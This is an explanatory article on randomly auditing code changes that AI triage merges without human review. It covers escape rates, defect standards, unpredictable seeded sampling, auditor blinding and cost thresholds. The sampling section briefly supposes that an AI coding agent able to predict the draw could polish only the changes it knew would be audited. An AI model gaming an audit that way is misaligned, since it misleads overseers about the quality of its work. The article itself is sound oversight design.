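# Random audits of code changes that skipped human review

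## Why the changes nobody reviewed have to be sampled

Software teams that no longer have a person read every change they merge can check quality with a random audit. Engineers closely read a small random sample of the changes merged without human review, and the team uses the number of serious defects they find to estimate how common such defects are among all the unreviewed changes. Factories, accountants and litigators have long used the same kind of sampling. Software teams now need it because AI produces code faster than people can read it.

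A code change is a set of added, altered and deleted lines that a programmer (or, now, an AI agent) proposes for a shared body of code, usually with a note on its purpose. Most companies call it a pull request, or PR; Meta calls it a diff. In code review, another engineer reads the proposal, comments on it, and either approves it or asks for revisions. After approval, the change merges into the shared code and goes out with the product. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's reviewers catch defects, make code easier to read and suggest better designs, and that programmers hold themselves to a higher standard because they know colleagues will look at their work.

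All of that depends on reviewers keeping up, and at Meta they are falling behind. Adams and colleagues report that over one year the average length of a change landed by a human rose 105.9%. The number of changes per developer rose 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that rise. If the two figures cover the same changes, each developer now lands roughly three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have thousands waiting for review. Other companies face similar pressure. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that volume alone could overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes anything an expert could not follow.

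One response is to stop requiring people to read changes that look harmless. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, used to require human approval for every pull request to its largest shared repository, which receives 400 or more a week. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that changes waited an average of 29 hours to merge, over half were approved without comment, and 18% were approved in under five minutes. Vercel concluded that mandatory review had become theater. The delay was real, but that conclusion goes a little far, since a careful reviewer wouldn't comment on a sound change either, and some of the value of review comes from the care people take before submitting their code.

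So Vercel added an automated triage step that decides which changes go to a human reviewer and which may merge without one. A language model reads each change with its title and description and labels it high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, security, data integrity or infrastructure count as high risk and go to a person. Styling, documentation, tests, refactoring (restructuring code without altering what it does) and features that are still switched off count as low risk. Whatever the label, a person reviews any change that touches at least 100 files or any part of the code with designated owners. The model labels a change low risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the changed lines themselves.

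Meta's triage has more layers, including a model that scores each change by how likely it is to cause a production incident, and a language-model reviewer that must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and find only safe kinds of edit. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, also triages changes. Over 19% of its pull requests now merge with no human reviewer, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*.

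Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a week. Its triage sends 400 of them to human reviewers and marks the other 600 as low-risk. Those 600 merge without human review and make up the skipped pool. Some may contain a defect serious enough, by a written standard, to have needed fixing before merge. A skipped change with such a defect is an escape. Each week the company picks 23 of the 600 at random and has engineers review them after they have merged. Each of these reviews is an audit, and its purpose is to measure how well the triage works. Over a 13-week quarter, the company audits 299 of the 7,800 skipped changes.

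### Three different rates

Suppose that 5% of the 400 changes that go to reviewers are defective when they arrive, and that 1% of the 600 that skip review are defective. Then 20 defective changes go to reviewers and 6 escape review, for a total of 26. The question "How much does the triage let through?" then has three correct answers.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Escape rate: escapes as a share of the skipped pool | 6 ÷ 600 | 1% |
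| Overall escape share: escapes as a share of all changes | 6 ÷ 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Miss share: escapes as a share of all defective changes | 6 ÷ 26 | 23% |

A manager who hears "1%" will probably form the opposite impression of the same week from one who hears that the triage misses nearly a quarter of all defective changes.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives the arithmetic that relates the three. It covers any filter that passes some items on for review and leaves out the rest, when a few of the items left out may have mattered. Let p₀ be the share of items the filter leaves out, η the share of those left-out items that matter, and π the share of all items that matter. The missed items, those that matter but were left out, are then a share r = p₀ × η of all items and a share L = r ÷ π of the items that matter. For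 the company, r is 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, and L is 0.006 ÷ 0.026, or about 0.23.

The gap between r and L widens as the items that matter get rarer. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which 1% of all items matter and an audit guarantees that the missed ones make up at most 0.5% of all items. The filter could still be missing half of the items that matter.

A triage that skipped 600 of the 1,000 changes at random would miss, on average, 60% of the defective ones, so the example's miss share of 23% is better than chance. With the same escape rate of 1%, the triage would do worse than chance if only 0.5% of the reviewed changes, or 2 of the 400, were defective. It would then miss 6 of the 8 defective changes, or 75%.

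The overall escape share can also rise while the escape rate falls. Suppose the company loosens its triage so that 800 changes skip review each week instead of 600, and 0.6% of the extra 200 are defective. The escape rate falls from 1% to 0.9%, but the number of escapes rises from 6 a week to an average of 7.2 because more changes skip review.

Real triage systems show the same pattern. Adams and colleagues explain Meta's risk score with an example setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause production incidents, so its miss share is 40%. The missed changes are spread across the other 90%, and a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. Someone who read a few dozen unflagged changes would most likely find nothing wrong.

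An audit of the skipped pool measures the escape rate directly. Multiplying that rate by 0.6, a figure the company can get from its merge records, gives the overall escape share. The miss share is harder to measure because it also requires a count of defective changes in the reviewed pool. Reviewers' comments supply that count only if the reviewers apply the same written standard as the auditors and catch most of the defective changes.

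### What the reviewed changes leave open

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the company cannot work out the escape rate from the 400 reviews a week that it already pays for. The proof is short enough to go through in full.

A procedure could calculate an upper limit, T, on the overall escape share from the triage's decisions, the text of every change, and the reviewers' verdicts on the 400 changes they read. The company requires only that, whatever the truth about the changes, T equal or exceed the true share at least 95% of the time.

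Suppose that in World A, 20 of the 400 reviewed changes are defective and so are 6 of the 600 skipped ones. World B has the same reviewed changes with the same 20 defects, but all 600 skipped changes are defective. The procedure gets the same input in both worlds, because they differ only in verdicts that nobody has given, so its answers must be the same in both. In World B the overall escape share is 600 out of 1,000, so to meet the company's demand, T must be 60% or more at least 95% of the time. T must then be 60% or more just as often in World A, where the true share is 0.6%. The company already knew that escapes could not exceed 60% of its changes, since only 60% of them skipped review.

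The result would be the same with 400,000 reviewed changes instead of 400, and with reviewers who never made a mistake. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also show that an audit meant to rule out a given number of misses can reduce the number of excluded items it must inspect by at most a constant factor, even if it is given the correct label for every item in the reviewed pool.

The argument works just as well if we replace World B, which is absurd because nobody thinks every documentation fix is broken, with a milder alternative in which 60 of the 600 skipped changes are defective, ten times as many as in World A. The reviewed pool would look the same, and any limit below 6% of all changes would be wrong. To rule out that world without opening a skipped change, the company has to assume something about the skipped pool, for instance that defects become steadily rarer as the risk score falls,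 so that skipped changes must be cleaner than the cleanest reviewed ones. This may well be true, but it is more or less the claim that the triage works, which is what is in question.

A second language model could label the 600 changes instead, but people would still have to read some of them to find out how often the model misses defects in changes that look harmless. Reverts (changes that the team later undoes) and outages can also reveal defects in changes that skipped review, but only those that somebody noticed.

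The same restriction applies in financial auditing. *AS 2315* is the audit-sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. Under the standard, an auditor cannot detect entries missing from an account by sampling the entries that are there. To find sales that a company made but never recorded, the auditor might sample shipping documents. The sample has to come from a source that includes the missing items, and for escapes that source is the pool of changes that skipped review.

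### Factories, ledgers and lawsuits

Sampling of this kind developed in manufacturing. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig devised it for the Bell System, the American telephone network, which bought and made too many parts to afford testing each one. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) used probability theory to decide, at the least inspection expense, whether a buyer should accept a batch, or lot. Their fuller account, *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941), dates the underlying ideas to 1924 and 1927.

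In one of Dodge and Romig's examples, a lot holds 1,000 pieces, and the buyer wants at most a 10% chance (the "consumer's risk") of accepting a lot in which 3% are defective. The product normally runs at 0.45% defective. The plan that requires the least inspection on average is to inspect 170 pieces at random and accept the lot if no more than 2 (the "allowable defect number", or acceptance number) are defective. If 3 or more are defective, the buyer inspects the whole lot. The buyer inspects an average of 205 pieces per lot.

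Much of this carries over to code, with a week's or a quarter's skipped changes as the lot, but some of it does not suit code well. Dodge and Romig assume that an inspector never overlooks a defect, but a person reading code can. They want the pieces in a lot to come from the same essential conditions, whereas a pool of skipped changes may mix spelling corrections with rewritten functions. They use the defect count only to choose an action, not to estimate the quality of the lot. The factory sample also came from the entire lot, with no filter removing suspicious pieces first, so they did not have to ask what share of the defects a filter had missed.

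Auditors adopted random sampling gradually. Accountants knew about it by 1933, according to National Academies Press' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*. At first they apparently used it only to measure how often transactions broke a company's own procedures. Statisticians call this attribute sampling, because each item either has the fault or does not. Tucker and Lordi (1997), in *Early efforts of the U.S. public accounting profession*, trace the later push for statistical methods partly to their benefits in industry and partly to a worry that auditors' traditional way of picking samples might not hold up if a statistician challenged it in court.

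The closest parallel to the code audit is the elusion test, which is used in lawsuits. In discovery, each side must hand over the documents that bear on the case. When there are hundreds of thousands of emails, lawyers use search terms or software to pick out those likely to be relevant. The rest, plus any documents that a reviewer has read and judged irrelevant, form the null set. For the elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the null set. The share that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate, which corresponds to the escape rate in a code audit.

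A patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how such a figure can mislead. Deal Genius handed over 54 documents in March 2023, then sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set, those its searches had not returned. It found 2 relevant documents, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Philip Favro, the court's special master, ruled on the dispute that July in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. By then the null set had grown to 662,502 documents, and at 0.08% it would hold about 530 relevant ones. Because the sample turned up only two, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to about 1,700. Using the estimate of 530, the same elusion rate means the searches missed nine in ten relevant documents if only the 54 handed over in March count as found, but about a fifth if the well over two thousand other documents Deal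 Genius produced late in the case count too.

One extra search term then turned up 28 more documents, all relevant and none of them in the sample. This is only weak evidence against the test, though Favro took it as a reason for doubt. A sample that takes one document in 246 has about an 89% chance of containing none of any particular 28, and 28 is well within the estimate of 530. The order makes a stronger point when it cites a glossary by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, who warn that a low elusion rate counts only what a search missed, not what it found. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, recommends sampling the documents that reviewers have already judged as well as the null set. The company with 1,000 changes a week would likewise need to audit some of the 400 reviewed changes, by the same written standard, whenever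 it wants to know the miss share.

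## Defining a defect and drawing the sample

Auditors need to write down what counts as a defect before they draw the sample, because if they decide while they read, they can arrive at almost any defect rate. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, gives an idea of how much such judgments can vary. Four maintainers, the engineers who decide what goes into an open-source project, said whether they would merge proposed changes to their own projects. AI agents had written most of the changes, but people had written 47 of them, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47.

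If the company with 1,000 changes a week asked its auditors "Would you have merged this?", the audit would show a defect rate of about 32% even if the skipped changes were as good as those 47. That would hide an escape rate of 1%. Much of the disagreement seems to have been over finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the 47 as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

A narrower question works better, such as the one used for the AI reviewers at Rewind, a company that backs up other companies' data. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) reports that each reviewer works from the question "If this is wrong in production, what user-facing behavior breaks?" Rewind forbids them to comment on naming or ask for more code comments. Human auditors can follow the same rule if they are required to write down, for each escape they report, who would do what and what would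 then go wrong.

Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) gives financial auditors a general form of this advice in its *Application and Other Explanatory Material*. The definition of an error should include every condition relevant to the purpose of the audit and no others. If a clerk credits a payment to the wrong customer, for example, the total that customers owe stays the same. An auditor testing that total may exclude the error, even if it is important elsewhere.

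For the company, a workable standard could have four classes.

| Class | What it covers | Escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Security holes, lost or corrupted data, wrong charges, outages | Yes |
| Serious | The change fails at its main purpose, or breaks something else that people rely on | Yes |
| Minor | Cosmetic faults and small inconveniences that could wait for a later fix | No |
| Style | Naming, formatting, comments, the arrangement of the code | No |

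A defect is "serious" if it breaks core functionality or damages other code, two of the reasons METR's maintainers could give for rejecting a change. Their third reason, code quality, falls under style. Poor style costs a company money over the years, but auditors disagree about it too much to count it together with defects such as lost data. A change with three serious defects counts as one escape because the escape rate is a share of changes.

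### Three hard cases

The standard is vague in a few cases. One is a change that rewords an error message on the login page. The company's rules send all login code to a human reviewer, but the triage marked this change low-risk and it merged without review. The triage broke that rule, but the new message needed no fixing, so the change is not an escape.

In financial auditing, a payment with no sign of the required approval may still be proper, so the PCAOB expects broken controls to be more common than wrong entries in the accounts. The company should record the login change as a misroute and count misroutes separately from escapes. At an escape rate of 1%, 23 audits a week find an escape about once a month, while misroutes may be frequent enough to give an earlier warning. The two problems also need different fixes. A misroute means that the triage misapplied its rules, whereas an escape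 that the triage routed correctly means that the rules are too loose.

The second case is a bug behind a feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release. Vercel's triage treats code behind a switched-off flag as low-risk, and such a bug harms nobody on the day it merges. But switching the feature on later may take only a click or a one-line change, and the person who approves that line has no particular reason to reread the code behind the flag, though the team may test the feature first.

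Dormant code caused a serious Google outage in June 2025. According to Google's account, quoted in Willison (2025), the faulty code went out region by region without trouble because the part that failed would run only after a certain kind of policy change. On June 12, such a change, containing blank fields, spread worldwide within seconds and made the software crash repeatedly. The code was not behind a flag, which Google counted among the faults, but the outage shows that a trouble-free rollout is poor evidence about code that has not run. The auditor should therefore judge code behind a flag as if the flag were on, count a qualifying defect as an escape, and label it latent so that the company can report the rate with and without such cases. Unfinished code is not a defect if the change's description lists what is missing.

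The third case is a change that arrives without a test. METR told its maintainers to ignore missing tests, and the company should do the same, since a missing test breaks nothing for a user. An auditor who distrusts untested code can run it, and if it fails, that failure is the defect. Changes that consist only of tests are harder to classify. Vercel's triage counts them as low-risk, so there may be many among the changes that skipped review. One of Rewind's AI reviewers looks for tests that load the new code without checking what it does. Adding such a test leaves users no worse off, and objections to how it is written belong under style. But a change that disables a working test of payments, for example, removes a protection people rely on, and the standard can reasonably class it as serious.

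Before the first audit, two or three engineers should separately apply the draft definition to a few dozen old changes, then rewrite any wording they interpreted differently.

### Listing everything that skipped review

Triage applies to each change separately, so the auditor should sample individual changes. A deployment, the release of new code to users, may include many changes. If each deployment held 20 skipped changes and 1% of those were escapes, about 18% of deployments would contain at least one, and that figure would shift whenever the company changed its release schedule. Engineers also submit stacked series, in which each change builds on the one before. The triage may send some changes in a series to a reviewer and pass the rest, so there is no single decision on the whole series to check. The auditor should read neighboring changes for context and assign a defect caused by a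 combination of changes to the one whose merge introduced it.

Counting by change makes the defect rate depend on how authors divide their work. A feature with one bug is one defective change out of one if the author submits it whole, but one out of five if the author splits it into five changes. North mentions that another company, Rootly, stopped keeping changes small because AI agents tend to build whole features. A shift like that could raise the escape rate even if the code were no worse, so the company should note the size of each change it audits.

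The safest way to list the changes that skipped human review is to take every merge of the week from the shared code's history and remove those that a person approved beforehand. The triage's own log may be incomplete. Adams and colleagues describe automated scripts at Meta that make the same mechanical edit in many places. Once an engineer has approved such a script, its changes skip the AI reviewer, so a list compiled from the AI reviewer's log would omit them all.

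The list includes merges by bots, emergency fixes pushed through without review, and reverts, which can bring back an old bug along with the old code. The triage may never have marked an emergency fix low-risk, but for this audit any rule or override that lets a change merge unread counts as part of the triage. A change that the team has since undone stays on the list, and the auditor judges it as it stood when it merged. Changes that a person reads only after they merge, as under Meta-style rules, also stay, because they were unread at the time.

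An incomplete list does damage that a larger sample cannot repair. Suppose the company's list omits 60 of the 600 skipped changes, mostly night-time fixes and bot merges, and that 3 of the week's 6 escapes are among them. The listed changes then have an escape rate of 3 ÷ 540, or 0.56%, while the missing ones have a rate of 5%. The true rate is the weighted average of the two:

0.9 × 0.56% + 0.1 × 5% = 1%

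An audit of the list estimates 0.56%, however many changes the auditors read. Nothing in the sample would reveal the problem.

Election officials face the same difficulty when they draw ballots for a recount from an inaccurate inventory. In *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, Bañuelos and Stark (2012) prove that a simple remedy works if the officials know an upper limit on the number of ballots. They draw from the full number, listed or not, and assume the worst about any drawn ballot they can't find. The company can get its upper limit by subtracting human approvals from merges. If that gives 600 and the list has 540 entries, it draws numbers from 1 to 600 and counts any number above 540 as an escape. That would add two or three supposed escapes to a typical week's 23 audits, which gives the company a strong incentive to find the missing changes. They are easier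 to find than missing ballots because the merge history is already on file.

### Drawing 23 changes nobody could have predicted

An author who knew which changes the auditors would read could take special care over only those. An AI agent with access to the selection program could do the same. The draw therefore has to be unpredictable beforehand, but anyone should be able to repeat it afterwards to check that the company did not hand-pick the sample.

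*Consistent Sampling with Replacement* (Rivest, 2018) gives a method that does both. It uses SHA-256, a public hash function that turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The company's weekly draw would go as follows.

1. When the week closes, the company freezes the list of 600 changes and publishes a hash of the file, so that a later alteration would show.
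2. Someone outside the team that runs the triage rolls a ten-sided die 20 times in front of a witness. The 20 digits are the seed.
3. A short program joins the seed to each change's identifier, hashes the result, and scales it to a "ticket number" between 0 and 1.
4. The 23 changes with the lowest ticket numbers are the sample.
5. Once the auditors have finished, the company publishes the seed, and anyone with the list can repeat the draw.

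The method of choosing the seed by rolling dice comes from *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018), a proposal for election audits. It also explains why the list must be final before the dice are rolled. A cheat who learned the seed early could arrange the ballots so that the audit sampled only good ones. Twenty rolls of a ten-sided die give 10²⁰ possible seeds, far too many for anyone to prepare for.

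Rivest's method also lets a company that decides 23 audits were too few take the next-lowest tickets and still count the audits it has already done. If ten forgotten merges are found on Tuesday, the program gives them tickets from the same seed and adds them to the order without rearranging the rest.

Some companies will want to select changes as they arrive rather than at the end of the week. The seed must then be chosen before the changes exist and kept secret. The company publishes a hash of the seed at the start of the quarter, uses the seed for every change, and reveals it at the end of the quarter so that anyone can check it against the hash. The program selects a change if its ticket number is below 23 ÷ 600, or about 0.038, which gives an average of 23 changes a week, though the number varies. Whoever holds the seed can predict the draw, so that person should not write code that might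 skip review, and no coding agent should be able to read the seed. The identifier should be a number assigned by the server, because someone who knew the seed and could choose the identifier could keep trying new ones until the change escaped selection.

Engineers will sometimes ask for an audit of a change that worries them. The company should do the audit but keep the result out of the escape rate. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) applies the same rule to ballots that someone picks by hand, which count only if the random draw also picks them.

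The auditors have to read the 23 changes they drew, including dull ones such as 2,000 lines of regenerated settings. Skipping long or obscure changes in effect removes them from the list, which creates the same bias as in the example of the 60 missing changes. AUASB permits a replacement only when the test does not apply to the item, as when an auditor testing whether payments were approved draws a check that the company had properly voided. The equivalent for code is a change that never belonged on the list, perhaps because a person did approve it before it merged. The auditors replace it with the change that has the next-lowest ticket.

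A change may be impossible to audit, for example because the only engineer who understood that system has left. Under AUASB's rule, an item that the auditor cannot test by any suitable means counts as a failure. This is harsh and may overstate the escape rate a little, but the alternative is worse because it would count the least understood code in the company as clean.

### Before the merge or after it

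An audit before the merge can stop a defect from reaching users. Meta could audit its bots' changes during the set period they wait before landing, when a person can already reject them. But an audit before the merge is hard to tell apart from ordinary review. The author learns that someone is reading, answers questions and fixes things, so the auditor measures a change that has already been improved. The audit also brings back some of the delay that the triage was meant to remove. At Vercel, the median change that skipped review merged in half an hour, compared with 2.3 hours for one that a person reviewed.

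The audits also give little protection. At an escape rate of 1%, the company's 7,800 skipped changes a quarter include 78 escapes. Its 299 audits would catch about 3 of them, even if the auditors missed nothing, and the other 75 would ship. The audits are meant to measure the triage, so a company that wants to prevent those escapes should send more changes to human review.

Auditing after the merge delays nobody and shows the auditor exactly what the triage let through, but defects ship before the audit can catch them. Intercom takes 12 minutes on average to get merged code running in production, so customers may already have encountered a bug by the time an audit finds it the following week. Auditing after the merge is still the better choice for the example company, as long as auditors start within a few days and report anything critical immediately, before they write up the verdict. Where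 a single missed defect could be disastrous, the company shouldn't rely on a sample, whether it audits before or after the merge.

### What auditors should not know

Seeing an AI reviewer's output changes how auditors read code. In an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed programs, sometimes unaided and sometimes starting from an AI-written review. When they had the AI review, they kept 89% of the issues it raised and looked mostly at the lines it flagged, but found no more high-severity issues than they did unaided. The experiment did not test a bare verdict of "low risk", which points to no lines, but such a verdict seems unlikely to make anyone read more closely.

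Knowing who wrote the code can also change how reviewers judge it, in ways that are hard to predict. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that 12 participants (37.5%) changed their criteria for code with an AI label. Those who trusted AI more expected few logical errors and looked at readability instead, while those who trusted it less expected more logical errors. One test manager gave AI-labeled code little attention unless there was time to spare. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) found a bias against AI among 111 students and 14 professionals who chose between security fixes. When they learned that an AI had written the fix they preferred, they tended to switch to the human-written one regardless of its technical merit. Because reviewers can err in either direction, a fixed correction would not make the audit results accurate.

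The company should therefore hide from its auditors the author, the triage's label and reasoning, any AI comments, and what later happened to the change. METR did much of this by loading each change into a private copy of the project as it stood at the time. METR acknowledges that maintainers might still have recognized an AI's style or remembered a merged patch. The company can ask its auditors to guess the source after each verdict and check whether they do better than chance.

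An auditor who knows that every change in the queue passed as low-risk will also expect to find nothing. To prevent this, the company can mix in seven more changes a week from the 400 that people reviewed, for 30 audits in all. The results are left out of the escape rate, but they provide the count needed to calculate the miss share, as long as auditors see each change as its author first submitted it. The reviewer might have had a defect removed before the change merged. Auditors can still recognize some of the reviewed changes, because a rewrite of the payment system, for example, obviously didn't skip review. At Vercel, 43% of low-risk changes still get a voluntary review, and changes like those would blend in better.

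### Time, disputes and records

Auditors need time to trace how a change affects the code around it. Intercom's AI reviewer once flagged a one-line wording change that looked harmless but contradicted a check elsewhere in the code. Intercom doubts that any human reviewer would have noticed unless they had recently written that check. At 45 minutes each, 30 audits a week take 22.5 hours, a little over half of one engineer's time. An auditor who runs out of time should pass the change to someone who knows that code, and never mark it clean by default.

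Some verdicts will be contested, usually by the author. A second auditor should read every reported escape and an equal number of changes that the first auditor passed, without knowing which are which. If the second auditor read only the reported escapes, corrections could only lower the rate. A third engineer settles any disagreement using the written standard. The author may supply facts but has no vote. Where the standard gives no answer, the company should count the change as an escape and clarify the wording for the next quarter, without changing past results. People will also want to dismiss embarrassing escapes as one-offs, which AUASB allows only in "extremely rare circumstances", after further work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the rest of the pool is unaffected.

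Intercom already keeps the review comments, approval decision, test results and merge event for every change its AI approves, and Rewind links each incident to the AI's verdict on the change involved. For an audit, the company should also keep the frozen list, the seed and the program used to draw the sample, and the reason for every replacement. For each audited change, it should record the first and final verdicts, the severity, the sentence describing what would break, any misroute, the minutes spent and the auditor's confidence, which METR recorded on a scale of 1 to 10. It should also record which version of the triage passed the change, including the model and its instructions, because an escape rate measured under one version may not apply to the next.

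## Deciding what escape rate is too high

A company wouldn't reach an escape rate of zero even if people reviewed every change, because reviewers miss defects too. A sensible limit is the rate at which reviewing the skipped changes would start to save more money than the reviewers' time costs. The company should set that limit before the first audit, since anyone who already knows the result will be tempted to choose a limit just above it.

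### The break-even rate

Let e be the escape rate and d the detection rate, which is the probability that a reviewer finds a qualifying defect that is present. Let R be the cost of a review and C the cost of an escaped defect. C includes only the extra cost of dealing with the defect after the merge, since somebody has to fix it either way. A review of one skipped change has a probability of e × d of catching an escape, and it saves C when it does. Reviewing every change therefore pays when

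e × d × C > R, or e > R ÷ (d × C)

Suppose a review costs $50, an escaped defect costs $5,000, and reviewers catch half of the defects. Reviewing the skipped changes then breaks even at an escape rate of 50 ÷ (0.5 × 5,000), or 2%. The company with 600 skipped changes a week would spend $30,000 a week to review them all.

| Escape rate | Escapes a week | Caught by review | Saving | Saving minus cost |
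|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 3 | $15,000 | −$15,000 |
| 2% | 12 | 6 | $30,000 | $0 |
| 3% | 18 | 9 | $45,000 | +$15,000 |

This formula depends on d, which the company doesn't know because nobody has counted the defects that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 80% of defects, break-even falls to 1.25%, and if they catch only 25%, it rises to 4%.

Fortunately, the company can do without d. Auditors who read changes the way ordinary reviewers do will miss the same share of defects, so the audited rate, a, equals e × d. Putting a into the formula gives

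a × C > R, or a > R ÷ C

The limit on the audited rate is 50 ÷ 5,000, or 1%, whatever the detection rate. The audit works much like the reviews that the company is considering bringing back, so those reviews would probably have missed any defect that the auditors miss.

The company sets its tolerable escape rate at 1% and compares the audited rate with that limit. If the true escape rate is 1% and the auditors miss half of the defects, they will find defects in about 0.5% of the changes they audit, which is well within the limit.

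This shortcut works only if the audits are similar to the reviews they are used to judge. A 45-minute audit costs $50 if an engineer's time costs about $67 an hour. If the company's reviewers usually spend 15 minutes on a change, they will probably find fewer problems than the auditors do. Comparing the escape rate with the 1% limit then shows whether 45-minute reviews would be worth their cost, but not whether the usual 15-minute reviews would.

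Some defects would get past any reviewer. Adams and colleagues report in a footnote that experts at Meta examined the production incidents in their study by hand and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have detected none of them. The company's own staff made these judgments in hindsight. If they are right, d was zero for those incidents, and human review would have saved nothing, however much the incidents cost. Better tests or slower rollouts might have helped.

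### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories have used the same formula for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, who helped shape modern quality control, gave a version of it in *Out of the Crisis* for manufacturers that buy parts from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) summarizes his rule. Suppose inspecting one part costs k₁ and repairing a finished product that contains a bad part costs k₂. The manufacturer should inspect no parts if the share of bad ones is below k₁ ÷ k₂, and every part if the share is above it.

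In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent 30 cents testing each integrated circuit it bought. A bad circuit cost $30 to fix once it was in a television, so testing would have broken even if 1% of the circuits were bad, but only 0.015% were. The testing wasted about 29.6 cents per circuit, or $17.76 for a television with 60 circuits. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, while a mistake cost $500 to correct later. Checking would break even at an error rate of 0.05%, and the actual rate was 0.1%, so the store saved money by checking every transaction.

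The rule never recommends inspecting half of the parts, and some algebra shows why. If the company reviews a share s of its skipped changes, the average cost per change is

s × R + (1 − s × d) × e × C

This cost changes linearly with s, at a rate of R − e × d × C. If that rate is positive, reviewing nothing is cheapest, and if it is negative, reviewing everything is cheapest. Auditing 23 changes a week, about 4% of the pool, is therefore worthwhile only because it shows whether the rate is positive or negative. SPC for Excel likewise cautions that a manufacturer that has stopped inspecting must still check enough parts to know that the supplier's process is in statistical control, meaning that the defect rate varies only by chance around a steady average.

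Deming's rule rests on four assumptions. The manufacturer is dealing with a single part, tests the final product before it ships, and has spare parts to replace bad ones. A bad part always makes the product fail its test, and a good part never does. Software breaks most of these assumptions. The skipped pool contains many kinds of change, and a defective one can pass every test and reach customers, where it costs far more than a repair at the factory. The simple rule also holds only if inspectors find every bad part, but Quality Magazine cites studies in which inspecting everything was at most 80% effective. Including d in the formula, or using the audited rate, corrects for this.

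Statistical control is harder to guarantee. Papadakis, a specialist in manufacturing inspection, pointed out in 1985 that the rule depends on continuous monitoring and on excluding batches made while the process was out of control. In the factory cases Papadakis analyzed, inspecting everything saved money where the rule recommended it. Deming hoped manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but several of these factories never got that far. Any new version of the triage or the coding agent can change the escape rate, so a good result last quarter doesn't justify stopping the audits.

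In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, Baudin (2017) calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but doubts that anyone can easily assess the cost of accepting a defective part. Most of that cost is damage to the company's reputation. For very rare defects, Baudin prefers gauges and mistake-proofing devices that check every part without adding labor or delay.

The software equivalent is an automated check, which has a far lower break-even rate than human review. Vercel pays about 5.4 cents for each automated risk assessment. At that price, a check would pay for itself if it caught one $5,000 defect in every 93,000 changes, though having people investigate false alarms would add to the cost.

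### Estimating the two costs

Published research gives little help with the dollar figures. According to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), earlier studies mostly measured the cost of review indirectly, in human attention, time or effort. Vercel and Meta report reverts and incidents, but not what they cost.

AI-written changes may take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. If cost rose in proportion, a $50 review would cost about $56 and the limit would rise to 1.1%.

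*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 people to rank eight review activities by the time they spend on each. For AI-written changes, running the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 to 4.91, while writing feedback moved down. The rankings can't show whether total review time grew, but they suggest that a company shouldn't assume a review consists only of reading.

The company will have to work out its own figures. To get R, it can multiply the minutes spent on each change, which are in the audit records, by the cost of an engineer's time. For C, it can add up what the past year's escaped defects cost in diagnosis and repair, support work, refunds and lost customers, then subtract what the same fixes would have cost before the merge. A $5,000 defect might consist of $2,000 for 30 hours of engineering, $1,000 of support work and $2,000 in refunds. The average should include escapes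 that somebody happened to fix before they did any harm. These are easy to overlook, and leaving them out makes C too high.

The limit depends heavily on these estimates:

| Cost of a review | Defect costs $1,000 | Defect costs $5,000 | Defect costs $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| $50 | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| $100 | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |

A company can time its reviews and get R roughly right. C could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

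### Rare defects that dominate the average

C is also an average, and a few very expensive defects can account for most of it. Suppose 95% of the defects cost $1,000 each and the other 5% cost $81,000 each. The average is still 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 81,000 = $5,000, but the expensive 5% account for 81% of the total cost.

At an audited rate of 1%, about four of the quarter's 78 detectable defects are expensive, and the 299 audits have only about a 14% chance of including at least one of them.

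In most quarters, an engineer who estimated C from the audited defects would get $1,000, which implies a limit of 5%. In a quarter when the auditors found three defects and one was expensive, the estimate would be about $27,700 and the limit 0.18%. The correct limit is 1% in both cases. To find ten expensive defects, the company would have to audit about 20,000 changes, more than it merges without review in half a year. So it has to estimate the cost of expensive defects from other evidence, such as several years of incident records, the number of customers who depend on a piece of code, and the penalties in its contracts. Even long records will underestimate the cost if the worst kind of failure hasn't happened yet.

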